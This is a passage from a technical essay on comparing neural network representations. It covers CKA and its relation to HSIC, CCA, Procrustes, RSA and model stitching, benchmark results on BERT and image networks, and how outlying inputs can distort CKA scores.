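The numerator of CKA comes from a measure of statistical dependence, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. It starts with two n by n tables, K and L, that record how similar each pair of inputs is in each network. A *kernel* is the function that computes these similarities. It must behave like an inner product, though possibly in a space with many more dimensions than the layer has neurons. The estimate of HSIC from n inputs is

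HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the matrix that subtracts means. CKA in its general form is HSIC(K, L) divided by the square root of HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L).

With the ordinary inner product as the kernel, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the other. It doesn't detect relationships that aren't linear. Suppose one network has a single neuron with activations −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and another has a single neuron with their squares, 1, 0 and 1. The second neuron depends entirely on the first, but their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is also zero.

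A Gaussian kernel, also called a radial basis function or RBF kernel, can detect such relationships. It sets

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

so similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls, and a small σ gives more importance to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which stops the score from depending on overall scale. With σ equal to the median distance, the two neurons in the example have a CKA of 0.26 instead of zero.

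At large bandwidths this kernel gives almost the same score as linear CKA. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The main steps are:

1. When σ is large, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ².
2. Centring removes the constant 1.
3. The remaining part is proportional to −½‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², which equals ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ − ½‖xᵢ‖² − ½‖xⱼ‖². The last two terms each depend on only one of the inputs, so centring the rows and columns removes them too.
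4. This leaves the centred inner products divided by σ², and the normalisation cancels the σ².

The result fails without centring. In Alvarez's counterexample, two inputs have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one table and (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the other. The uncentred linear score is 3/√14 ≈ 0.80, but the Gaussian score is 1 at every bandwidth, because the distances in the two tables are the same once divided by their medians.

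What counts as a large bandwidth depends on the data. Alvarez computes the ratio of the largest to the median distance between inputs in each table, and uses the larger of the two ratios. If σ, in units of the median distance, is well above this ratio, the Gaussian kernel gives nearly the same CKA as the linear one. Outliers raise the ratio. In high-dimensional spaces it tends to be close to 1, because most distances are similar.

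Kornblith and colleagues report that linear and Gaussian kernels agreed in most of their experiments, and they use linear CKA by default. The kernels differed on the translation encoders, where, after the addition step, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.4 matched 98.1 per cent of sublayers correctly, compared with 73.6 per cent for linear CKA. A bandwidth of 0.2 did hardly better than linear CKA. Anyone who uses a Gaussian kernel should therefore report the bandwidth and, ideally, choose it before seeing the scores.

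### CCA weighted by variance

CKA and CCA both measure how far the principal directions of two tables overlap, but they give these directions different weights. Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of YYᵀ, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …. Each eigenvalue is a squared singular value and is proportional to the variance along that direction. Then

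mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p,

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²),

where p is the smaller width. CCA counts every overlap equally, while CKA multiplies it by the variance that the direction has in each network. Linear regression falls between the two. The share of X's variance that a regression on Y explains weights each overlap by λᵢ alone. Accuracy on the image classifiers rose in the same order, from 10.6 per cent with no weights to 45.4 with weights from one network and 99.3 with weights from both.

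In the running example, X and Z have the same two principal directions, with eigenvalues 8 and 2 in X and 2 and 8 in Z. CCA is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and CKA is (8 × 2 + 2 × 8)/68 ≈ 0.47. Whitening both tables would make all the eigenvalues equal to 1, and CKA would equal the mean squared canonical correlation.

The weights also reduce the effect of faint noise without a cutoff. In the earlier example, two layers share 50 directions and each have 150 directions of unrelated noise, and CCA gives them about 0.25. If each noisy direction has a hundredth of the variance of a shared one, CKA is above 0.999. But the weights also make CKA insensitive to small components that a network may need, as experiments that delete components from a language model confirm.

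To find which directions produced the high scores, Kornblith and colleagues multiplied the eigenvectors of XXᵀ by YYᵀ. If the networks share a direction, YYᵀ should stretch it by about the same factor as XXᵀ does and hardly turn it. This held for the directions with the most variance, which were far fewer than the layer's neurons. In the 64-neuron layer just before the class scores, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Two such layers can therefore have a high CKA score and still differ considerably in the other dimensions.

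High scores could also arise because both networks group images of the same class together. To check this, Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for the images in each class and averaged the results. The pattern across layers was similar to the one for all images, so grouping by class can't fully explain the scores.

The translation encoders provide some evidence that the variance of each direction carries information. Every sublayer first normalises its input, then multiplies each column by a separate learned factor. This scaling doesn't affect CCA, so the accuracy of its mean correlation was 85.3 per cent both before and after the multiplication. The accuracy of linear CKA rose from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. CKA also showed a checkerboard pattern after the multiplication, because attention sublayers resembled other attention sublayers more than the feed-forward sublayers between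 them. The factors must have had something in common across seeds, because they helped to match the sublayers.

### Procrustes, and pairs that CKA scores near zero

Procrustes and CKA ignore the same transformations, provided that one centres and normalises the tables first. Both also depend on the singular values s₁, s₂, … of XᵀY. The Procrustes similarity adds up the singular values themselves and CKA adds up their squares:

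Procrustes similarity = Σ sᵢ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖),

linear CKA = Σ sᵢ² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Kornblith and colleagues explain the difference through two maximisation problems. Procrustes maximises tr(YᵀXQ) over all rotations Q, and a rotation weights every direction equally. The square root of the sum of squares is the maximum of tr(YᵀXW) over all matrices W of Frobenius norm 1. The best W can put most of its weight on the directions that the networks share most strongly. But W is not a rotation and doesn't preserve the geometry of X, so CKA doesn't provide a map from one network's vectors to the other's.

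Procrustes and CKA scores can differ a great deal. Procrustes gives X and Z the higher score, 0.8 against 0.47, whereas CKA is less affected by deleting the short arm of X. In simulations with random matrices, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* found pairs whose scores differed two- to threefold. The paper also proves that the squared Procrustes similarity lies between CKA divided by the square root of the product of the two Gram matrices' ranks and CKA multiplied by the smaller rank. With ranks in the hundreds, these bounds barely restrict one score given the other.

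Scores close to 1 are more informative. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, a mathematical study of when networks and brains must learn similar representations, prove that a high linear CKA guarantees a good fit by a rotation and one overall scale factor. They use the same inequality from operator theory as Maystre and colleagues did for the PIP distance. From their bound, the share of Y's variance that the fit leaves unexplained is at most

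√(2r(1 − CKA)/D).

Here r is at most the sum of the two widths, and D = (Σμⱼ)²/Σμⱼ² is the effective number of dimensions in Y, which equals Y's width if the variance is the same in every direction.

For two layers of 512 neurons with a CKA of 0.99, this limit is 0.2 if Y's variance is spread evenly over all 512 directions. If D is 20 or less, the limit exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. The actual fit may be much better, and the limit is tighter when the ranks are fixed and the non-zero eigenvalues stay well away from zero. But a CKA of 0.99 alone doesn't show that two wide layers are close to being rotated copies of each other.

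When the theorem does guarantee a good rotation, a linear regression must fit at least as well, because it can choose from more maps. A good regression doesn't guarantee a high CKA, however. Yamins and Nayebi construct pairs of networks that compute the same function and whose layers predict each other perfectly, although their CKA is close to zero:

1. Take two features of the input that are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
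2. In network A, give M neurons the first feature and one neuron the second. In network B, give one neuron the first feature and M neurons the second.
3. Divide the outgoing weight of each repeated feature among its copies, so that both networks produce the same output.

The eigenvalues are in the ratio M to 1 in A and 1 to M in B, so CKA = 2M/(M² + 1) and the Procrustes similarity is 2√M/(M + 1).

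| Copies M | Linear prediction | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | perfect | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | perfect | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 10 | perfect | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 100 | perfect | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The row for four copies has the same scores as X and Z, whose eigenvalues are also in the ratio 4 to 1. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that a low CKA proves little by itself, and they propose counting each distinct feature only once before computing it. This makes sense for comparing which features networks have, but it would discard information about which inputs lie close together and how easily a new classifier could learn from the layer, because extra copies of a feature increase its influence on both.

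A similar problem arises when researchers record only some of the neurons in a brain. If neurons that respond to similar things lie near one another, an electrode array in one patch records many near-copies of a few features. Yamins and Nayebi show that the score gets closer to its value for the full population as researchers sample more neurons uniformly, but recording more neurons from the same patch doesn't remove the bias.

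### Relatives in neuroscience and statistics

Neuroscientists had been comparing brains and models in a similar way for a decade before CKA reached deep learning. In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), described in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), researchers measure how a brain region or model responds to a set of stimuli and tabulate the distance between every pair of responses. They then compare this table with one from another region, person, species or model. *Representational maps in the brain* recounts an influential use of RSA, in which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and coworkers compared brain scans of people with recordings from single neurons in monkeys while both looked at images of animate and inanimate objects. The scans and the recordings have no units in common, but each yields a table with one row and one column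 per image.

*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that one version of RSA is identical to linear CKA. If D is the table of squared distances and K is the Gram matrix, then Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Centring the rows and columns with the matrix H removes Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ, leaving HDH = −2HKH. The factor −2 cancels because it appears for both networks, so the cosine between the two centred distance tables equals the cosine between the two centred Gram matrices. With a Gaussian kernel, CKA corresponds to RSA with distances that level off once two inputs are far enough apart.

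Most versions of RSA don't centre the distance tables, which can inflate the score. Suppose one neuron has activations 0, 0 and 1 on three inputs and another has −1, 1 and 0. Their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is zero. The squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are 0, 1 and 1 for the first neuron and 4, 1 and 1 for the second. The uncentred score is the cosine between these lists, which is 1/3. Williams notes that this score can't fall below 1/3 for any arrangement of three points in a plane.

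Other common versions of RSA use Pearson or rank correlations between the distances, which remove one overall mean instead of the mean of each row and column. Their agreement with CKA varies. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people's brains respond to scenes, used RSA to measure how similar each small area of the cortex was across people. Repeating the analysis with CKA gave scores that correlated at 0.91 with the original ones, though CKA was relatively higher in one part of the visual cortex and lower in the early visual areas. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of many vision models with brain data in which RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.64, so the choice between the two can change how models rank.

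Linear CKA is also identical to the *RV coefficient*, which Paul Robert and Yves Escoufier published in 1976. *Multivariate association between single-nucleotide polymorphisms in Alzgene linkage regions and structural changes*, which uses the coefficient to relate genes to brain scans, describes it as a generalisation of Pearson's r², the squared correlation. For example, if two tables have one column each and the correlation between the columns is 0.7, their CKA is 0.49. *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* reports that users of the coefficient in genomics had found that it comes close to 1 for unrelated tables with far more columns than rows. CKA therefore needs a correction for chance when there are few inputs.

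### Networks with too many layers

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to compare the layers within a single network. They took an image classifier similar to those in the matching test and repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.1 per cent for the original and 95.0 per cent at double depth, but fell to 93.2 per cent at four times the depth and 91.9 at eight times. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had high CKA scores with the last layer, which suggested they were adding little.

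A high score alone can't establish this, since layers could share their main directions and still differ in smaller ones that matter for classification. Kornblith and colleagues therefore trained a logistic regression probe on each layer. In the shallower networks, the classifier's accuracy kept improving with depth. In the deepest network, it stopped improving less than halfway through the layers, which is strong evidence that the later layers weren't making the classes easier to separate.

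Residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, showed no such stretch of redundant layers. Their CKA scores formed a grid. Activations taken just after an addition resembled those after other additions, but activations inside the blocks did not resemble one another in this way. The grid arises because each addition carries the earlier activations forward.

CKA matched the layers of networks of different depths in order, as if the deeper network had extra layers inserted between those of the shallower one. The variants of CCA and linear regression produced no clear pattern here. Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Only the early layers were similar. Scores against untrained networks were much lower, so the architecture alone didn't explain the similarity of the early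 layers.

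## BERT with components deleted: do the measures track behaviour?

Kornblith and colleagues judged similarity measures by whether they matched layers at the same depth. Ding and colleagues wanted a test tied to what networks can do. They argue that a good measure should be *sensitive*, reacting to changes that affect behaviour, and *specific*, ignoring changes that don't. They compared linear CKA, orthogonal Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA, mainly on BERT, a transformer language model that Google released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

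### A new seed and a damaged layer

The specificity test used pairs of BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Such models make similar predictions, so a layer should be close to its counterpart in the other model. Ding and colleagues compared each layer of one model with every layer of both, and averaged the results over five pairs. By projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 was further from its counterpart than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, with layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. By Procrustes, layer 7 was closer to its counterpart than to layers of its own model only if those layers were at least four or five layers away.

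The sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The probe was 80 per cent accurate with all components, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A deletion counted as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced layers exceeded the distance between the last layers of two models trained from different seeds.

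| Measure | Share deleted before the change is detectable | Components left | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | about 97% | about 23 | 63% |

A layer that has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing can therefore still have a higher CKA similarity to the original than an intact layer from another seed does.

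This order follows from the weight that each measure gives to small components, which is least for CKA. Suppose one keeps the k largest of p components, and let λᵢ be the squared singular values. Comparing the reduced table with the original gives

Procrustes similarity = √( Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ ),

linear CKA = √( Σᵢ≤ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ² ).

If k of the original p components are kept, the mean canonical correlation is k/p, regardless of the size of the deleted components, as long as the sum of the correlations is divided by the original width. Dividing by the narrower width, as is common for tables of unequal width, would give a perfect score no matter how many components were deleted.

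### Ranking distances against accuracy

Ding and colleagues then turned these two tests into a benchmark:

1. Collect representations that differ in seed, depth or the number of deleted components.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For every representation, record its distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps. A value of 1 means that they have the same order.

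Some tasks use probes, and others test the whole network *out of distribution*, on inputs unlike its training data. The BERT models in the out-of-distribution tests were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. HANS contains sentence pairs that share words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and two "stress tests" use antonyms and numbers. The image networks are residual networks (ResNets) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10C, which contains corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images. The table gives Spearman correlations.

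| What varies | Task | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed, layer | Probe: question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed, layer | Probe: sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed, deleted components | Probe: sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
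| BERT: both training seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| *Average for BERT* | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| ResNet: seed, layer | Probe: CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet: seed, layer | Probe: house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet: seed | CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

The image layers had more neurons than there were images, so CCA could not be used. The paper's summary table has two of the CIFAR-10C figures in the wrong columns, so the values above come from its detailed results.

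Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes because it rarely does much worse than the best measure. However, its average lead on the BERT tests is small, and CKA does better in every test where the layer varies.

The HANS result also casts doubt on the first warm-up test. The 100 models in this experiment differed only in their fine-tuning seed and were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. Distances computed on ordinary sentences partly tracked this variation, so some of the difference between seeds that the warm-up treated as noise must have been real. In the last layer, CKA tracked the HANS variation least, with a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA.

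No measure correlated usefully with behaviour on the stress tests or the corrupted images. Ding and colleagues present these as a challenge set on which no measure beats chance, but their layer-by-layer results are less uniform. The measures were at chance in most layers on the numerical test, but on the antonym test Procrustes reached conventional significance in seven of eight layers, CKA in six and projection-weighted CCA in five. These counts overstate the evidence, because the significance tests assume 100 independent models and these models shared ten pretraining seeds. A correlation near 0.2 is also too weak to predict which model will fail.

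### Is a gap in accuracy the right yardstick?

The benchmark has 30,480 entries, but 26,600 of them come from the CIFAR-10C row, which counts each of the 14 layers in 100 networks once for each of 19 types of corruption. The conclusions about BERT depend on two probes and three out-of-distribution tests, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that such a small set could miss other important behaviour.

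A more basic problem is that two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The benchmark treats their behaviour as the same, so it penalises a measure that puts them far apart. Choosing the most accurate model as the reference reduces this problem, because that model makes fewer mistakes that could differ from another's. The high correlations in the rows that vary the layer are also easier to obtain than they look, because probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and any distance that grows steadily with the gap between layers would do well there.

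Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated both kinds of test on ResNets and vision transformers with three image datasets. When seed and layer varied, correlations with probe accuracy ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for CKA and from about zero to 0.99 for Procrustes. When they deleted components from ResNets, Procrustes did worse than both CKA and projection-weighted CCA on all three datasets. This undermines the case for Procrustes as a safe default, although the formula in their paper only centres the tables, whereas Ding and colleagues also divide them by their norms. Without that step, differences in overall scale between layers can dominate the distance.

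### ReSi: six tests and 24 measures

The ReSi benchmark, which Klabunde and colleagues first posted in 2024, covers more kinds of behaviour. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. The language models are BERT, its smaller relative ALBERT, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. There are six tests:

1. **Accuracy.** Do models with less similar representations differ more in accuracy?
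2. **Outputs.** Do they differ more in the class probabilities they give to individual inputs?
3. **Random labels.** Does the measure group models by the share of random labels in their training data?
4. **Shortcuts.** Does it group them by how reliably an artificial clue gave away the label during training?
5. **Augmentation.** Does it group them by the amount of deliberately altered data in their training?
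6. **Layers.** Does similarity fall with the distance between two layers of one network?

The next table shows results for BERT on film reviews. The figures for accuracy, outputs and layers are correlations. Those for the grouping tests are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation and random scores would give about 0.44 for two groups of five models and 0.17 for five groups of five. "Gram difference" is the measure that ReSi credits to Yin and Shen, who introduced the PIP distance. "Neighbour overlap" compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two representations.

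| Test | Projection-weighted CCA | SVCCA | Procrustes | CKA | Gram difference | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.33 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Outputs | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
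| Layers | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

No measure performs best on every test, either here or in the benchmark as a whole. Across all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap performs best for images, and Procrustes ranks in the top half in every domain.

For the same models, CKA is unrelated to gaps in accuracy (−0.06) but moderately related to differences in individual outputs (0.48). Procrustes and SVCCA show the same pattern. Differences in accuracy therefore seem to be a poor measure of differences in behaviour when only the seed varies, and this may explain some of the failures in Ding and colleagues' challenge set.

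Projection-weighted CCA orders the layers of a single BERT model perfectly, but it correlates negatively with differences in output between models. This fits the warm-up result, in which the difference between seeds was much larger than the differences between layers.

The scores also depend on how the tables are prepared. Dividing by the norms lowers the Procrustes score on random labels from 0.86 to 0.49, so the size of the activations must carry information about memorisation.

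ReSi also has weaknesses. It uses only the last hidden layer, except in the layer test. Its grouping tests assume that models trained in the same way have similar representations, but Klabunde and colleagues note that models with identical behaviour can still work differently internally.

### What a linear readout can decode

One can average over a whole range of probes instead of relying on a few. CCA and linear CKA in effect already do this, since each measures the average agreement between linear decoders, with a penalty on the decoders' weights only in CKA.

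In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams derive CCA and CKA from one problem. For a target z, with one number for each of the n inputs, they find the weights w that maximise zᵀXw/n − ½wᵀGw, where the matrix G sets the penalty on the weights. These weights give the readout K_X z, where K_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/n, and the other network's readout is K_Y z. Over random targets with unit variance and no correlation between inputs, the inner product of the two readouts averages tr(K_X K_Y). After normalisation, this is CCA if G is the covariance matrix XᵀX/n, which penalises large outputs. It is CKA if G is a multiple of the identity, which penalises large weights.

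In the running example, suppose the target separates input 1 from input 2. With a penalty on the weights, the readout from X is four times as strong as the one from Z, because X places those two inputs farther apart. For a target that separates input 3 from input 4, the readout from Z is four times as strong as the one from X. With a penalty on the output only, X and Z give identical readouts for every target.

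Deleting small components from BERT's representations can reduce a trained probe's accuracy while hardly changing CKA. One reason is that CKA reflects readouts that respond weakly to small components. A trained probe can make up for a component's small size with a large weight if the penalty on weights is light.

For Procrustes the theory gives bounds instead of an equality. Scale K_X and K_Y so that each has trace 1. Let P be the Procrustes distance between the correspondingly scaled tables, and D² the average squared difference between the two readouts. Let R be the effective number of directions in which K_X and K_Y differ, which is at least 2. Then

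P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

A small Procrustes distance therefore implies that the readouts are close on average. The converse can fail when R is large, because many small differences can add up to a large P while D stays small. With a penalty on the weights, X and Z have P² = 0.4, R = 2 and D² = 0.72, which equals the upper limit.

The weak point is the assumption that targets are uncorrelated, which amounts to giving every input a random label. Real tasks usually give similar inputs similar labels. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams provide a version for other targets, tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where K_z describes how the targets for different inputs are related. They also show that the agreement for the least favourable target of unit length is the smallest eigenvalue of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). A user with a particular task in mind could compute either of these instead of the general average.

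### Stitching two networks together

*Model stitching*, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. It connects the early layers of network A to the late layers of network B with a small linear map, the *stitch*, and trains only this map. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, the two representations count as functionally similar.

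Stitching needs to be tested in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega point out that a layer often discards information, so its input may serve in place of its output but not the other way round. They fitted stitches both ways for pairs of layers from 58 image models and often found large differences in accuracy between the two directions. They therefore divide each result by the accuracy of the unstitched network and use the lower of the two.

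They also found that stitching nearly always worked when a simple map could reconstruct each representation from the other almost perfectly. Stitches often succeeded without such accurate reconstruction too, because a stitch needs only the information relevant to the task, so a successful stitch does not imply that the representations are similar. In fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked how well a rotation with scaling could reconstruct one layer from another (R² = 0.94), while SVCCA tracked it less closely (R² = 0.65). *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives theoretical support for the link between geometry and function by bounding the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment.

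Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give counterexamples in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. Stitching the first into the second and training the stitch on colour patches gave 100 per cent accuracy, although the patches contained no digits. They then replaced the first network with random vectors scattered around one centre per class. Stitching these vectors into a network trained on ImageNet gave 97 per cent accuracy before the third block and 100 per cent at later points. The network's accuracy on ImageNet itself was 76 per cent.

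The proposed explanation is that a stitch only has to map one set of well-separated clusters onto another. Accuracy fell as the noise around each centre was spread more widely. These experiments are more permissive than ordinary stitching because they train the stitch on a task that the receiving network never learned. But a network that relied on colour could also be stitched into one that relied on shape in the usual setting, where both had to classify coloured digits.

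How the stitch is fitted makes a large difference. Balogh and Jelasity compared stitches trained for accuracy on the task with stitches fitted by least squares to reproduce B's activations. They measured how often each method identified the same layer within one network, and the corresponding layer in a network trained from another seed. Guessing would succeed 12.5 per cent of the time for the ResNet and 8.3 per cent for the vision transformer.

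| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other seed, ResNet | Other seed, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch fitted to activations, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Stitch fitted to activations, judged by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
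| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

When stitches were trained on the task, a layer often looked more similar to some other layer than to itself. Balogh and Jelasity traced this to unnatural activations. They trained detectors to recognise activations unlike those a layer normally receives, and in most cases the detectors completely separated the output of task-trained stitches from B's own activations. The late layers still classified such activations correctly. *Model Stitching* (2022), by Hernandez and colleagues, had already reported unexpectedly high accuracy from stitching small ResNets.

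A failed stitch is harder to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider it good evidence that two representations are functionally different. Smith, Mannering and Marcu consider it inconclusive, because training may have missed a map that works. Their caution is justified for stitches trained on the task, where training can stop at a poor solution. Least squares finds the best linear fit to the activations directly, but that fit may not be the best one for the task.

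*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the stitched network must reproduce B's activations at every stage from the stitch to the layer before the output. This leaves less room for shortcuts than matching only the final output, and it doesn't penalise errors that wouldn't affect later layers.

### Language models that agree inside and differ in their answers

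Recent work on larger language models gives mixed evidence that CKA tracks behaviour. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Among the 14 smaller models, the mean CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four of them solved, and 0.830 on easy problems, which at least ten solved. Pairs of models that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). If CKA tracked behaviour, one would expect the opposite in both cases. Mathematics problems fit that expectation, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

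Unlike the BERT tests, these comparisons use a different set of problems for each figure, and CKA depends on the inputs as well as the networks. Hard and easy problems may differ in length, topic or format, any of which could change the score. Each set also contained only about 200 problems, far fewer than the columns in these models' layers, which can inflate CKA. More importantly, models with random weights had a higher mean CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high score needn't reflect anything the models have learned.

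*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) provides some evidence that CKA does track behaviour. It reports consistent trends between the CKA of two language models and their behaviour when they interact, across four versions of CKA and two ways of combining scores from different layers. These trends could arise because related models have both similar representations and similar behaviour, so they don't show that CKA can predict the behaviour of unrelated models.

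One reason for the mixed results may be that overall scores hide disagreement about fine distinctions. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models with a version of representational similarity analysis that can give more weight to nearby inputs. Over all pairs of sentences, the rank correlation between two models' distances averaged about 0.53. It fell to about 0.10 when they kept only the nearest 0.5 per cent of neighbours for each sentence. Restricting a correlation to a narrow range of distances tends to lower it, but Wu and Khosla constructed examples in which neighbourhoods agree better than the overall layout, so their method doesn't always produce a drop.

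They then altered the sentences given to one model in each pair and left the other model's unchanged. Changing logical scope, meaning which part of a sentence a word such as "not" or "every" applies to, reduced the agreement much more than changing sentence structure or who did what to whom.

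## Changing the score without changing the network: what moves CKA

A small group of inputs can largely determine a CKA score. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022) shows that this makes it possible to raise or lower the scores between a network's layers while barely changing its accuracy. Its main theorem compares a table of representations with a copy in which the representations of some inputs are all shifted by the same vector.

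### One outlying input

In the running example, X places its four inputs at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose we move only input 3 up by c. The middle column compares X with this altered copy. The last column compares X with the distorted table Z after the same move in both.

| Distance c | X and its altered copy | X and Z, input 3 moved in both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
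| 3 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.16 | above 0.999 |

One outlier can therefore make two nearly identical tables look different, or two different tables look nearly identical.

To see why, let ρ be the share of inputs that move and v the direction, a unit vector. After centring, each moved row has gained (1 − ρ)cv and each of the others has lost ρcv. Write these coefficients of cv as a column m, with entries 1 − ρ and −ρ. The Gram matrix then gains c²mmᵀ, while its other new terms grow only in proportion to c. For large c almost nothing else matters, and the CKA between X and the copy approaches

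mᵀXXᵀm / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖m‖²) = ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖μ‖²/E‖x‖² · √D.

Here μ is the mean of the moved inputs in the original centred table, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of a row, and D is the effective number of dimensions of X. The right-hand side is the limit that Davari and colleagues prove. In the example, ρ = ¼, ‖μ‖² = 1, E‖x‖² = 2.5 and D = 1.47, so the limit is 0.16. The limit does not depend on v, the direction in which the inputs move.

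To estimate how far they have to move, we can find where the new term matches the old Gram matrix in size, which is when c²‖m‖² = ‖XXᵀ‖. For a single input among n, this distance is about √n/D^¼ times the typical (root-mean-square) length of a row. With 10,000 inputs and D = 16, that is 50 times the typical length. If a tenth of the inputs move together, less than twice the typical length is enough.

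Davari and colleagues tried both kinds of shift on a nine-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, using the last layer before the output and 10,000 training images. When they moved a whole class in a direction that crossed no class boundary, CKA quickly fell to about zero, although one linear classifier sorted both the original and the shifted table with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered the score drastically, but only at a much greater distance. On artificial data, Gaussian kernels gave similar drops unless the bandwidth was as small as 0.2 times the median distance.

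### Drawing a chosen heat map

Researchers usually present CKA scores as a heat map, a grid with one coloured cell for each pair of layers. Davari and colleagues trained networks to produce heat maps they chose. One term in the training loss kept the network's outputs close to those of the original, and the other penalised differences between its heat map and the target. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

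| Target heat map | Convolutional network, linear CKA | Convolutional network, Gaussian kernel | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
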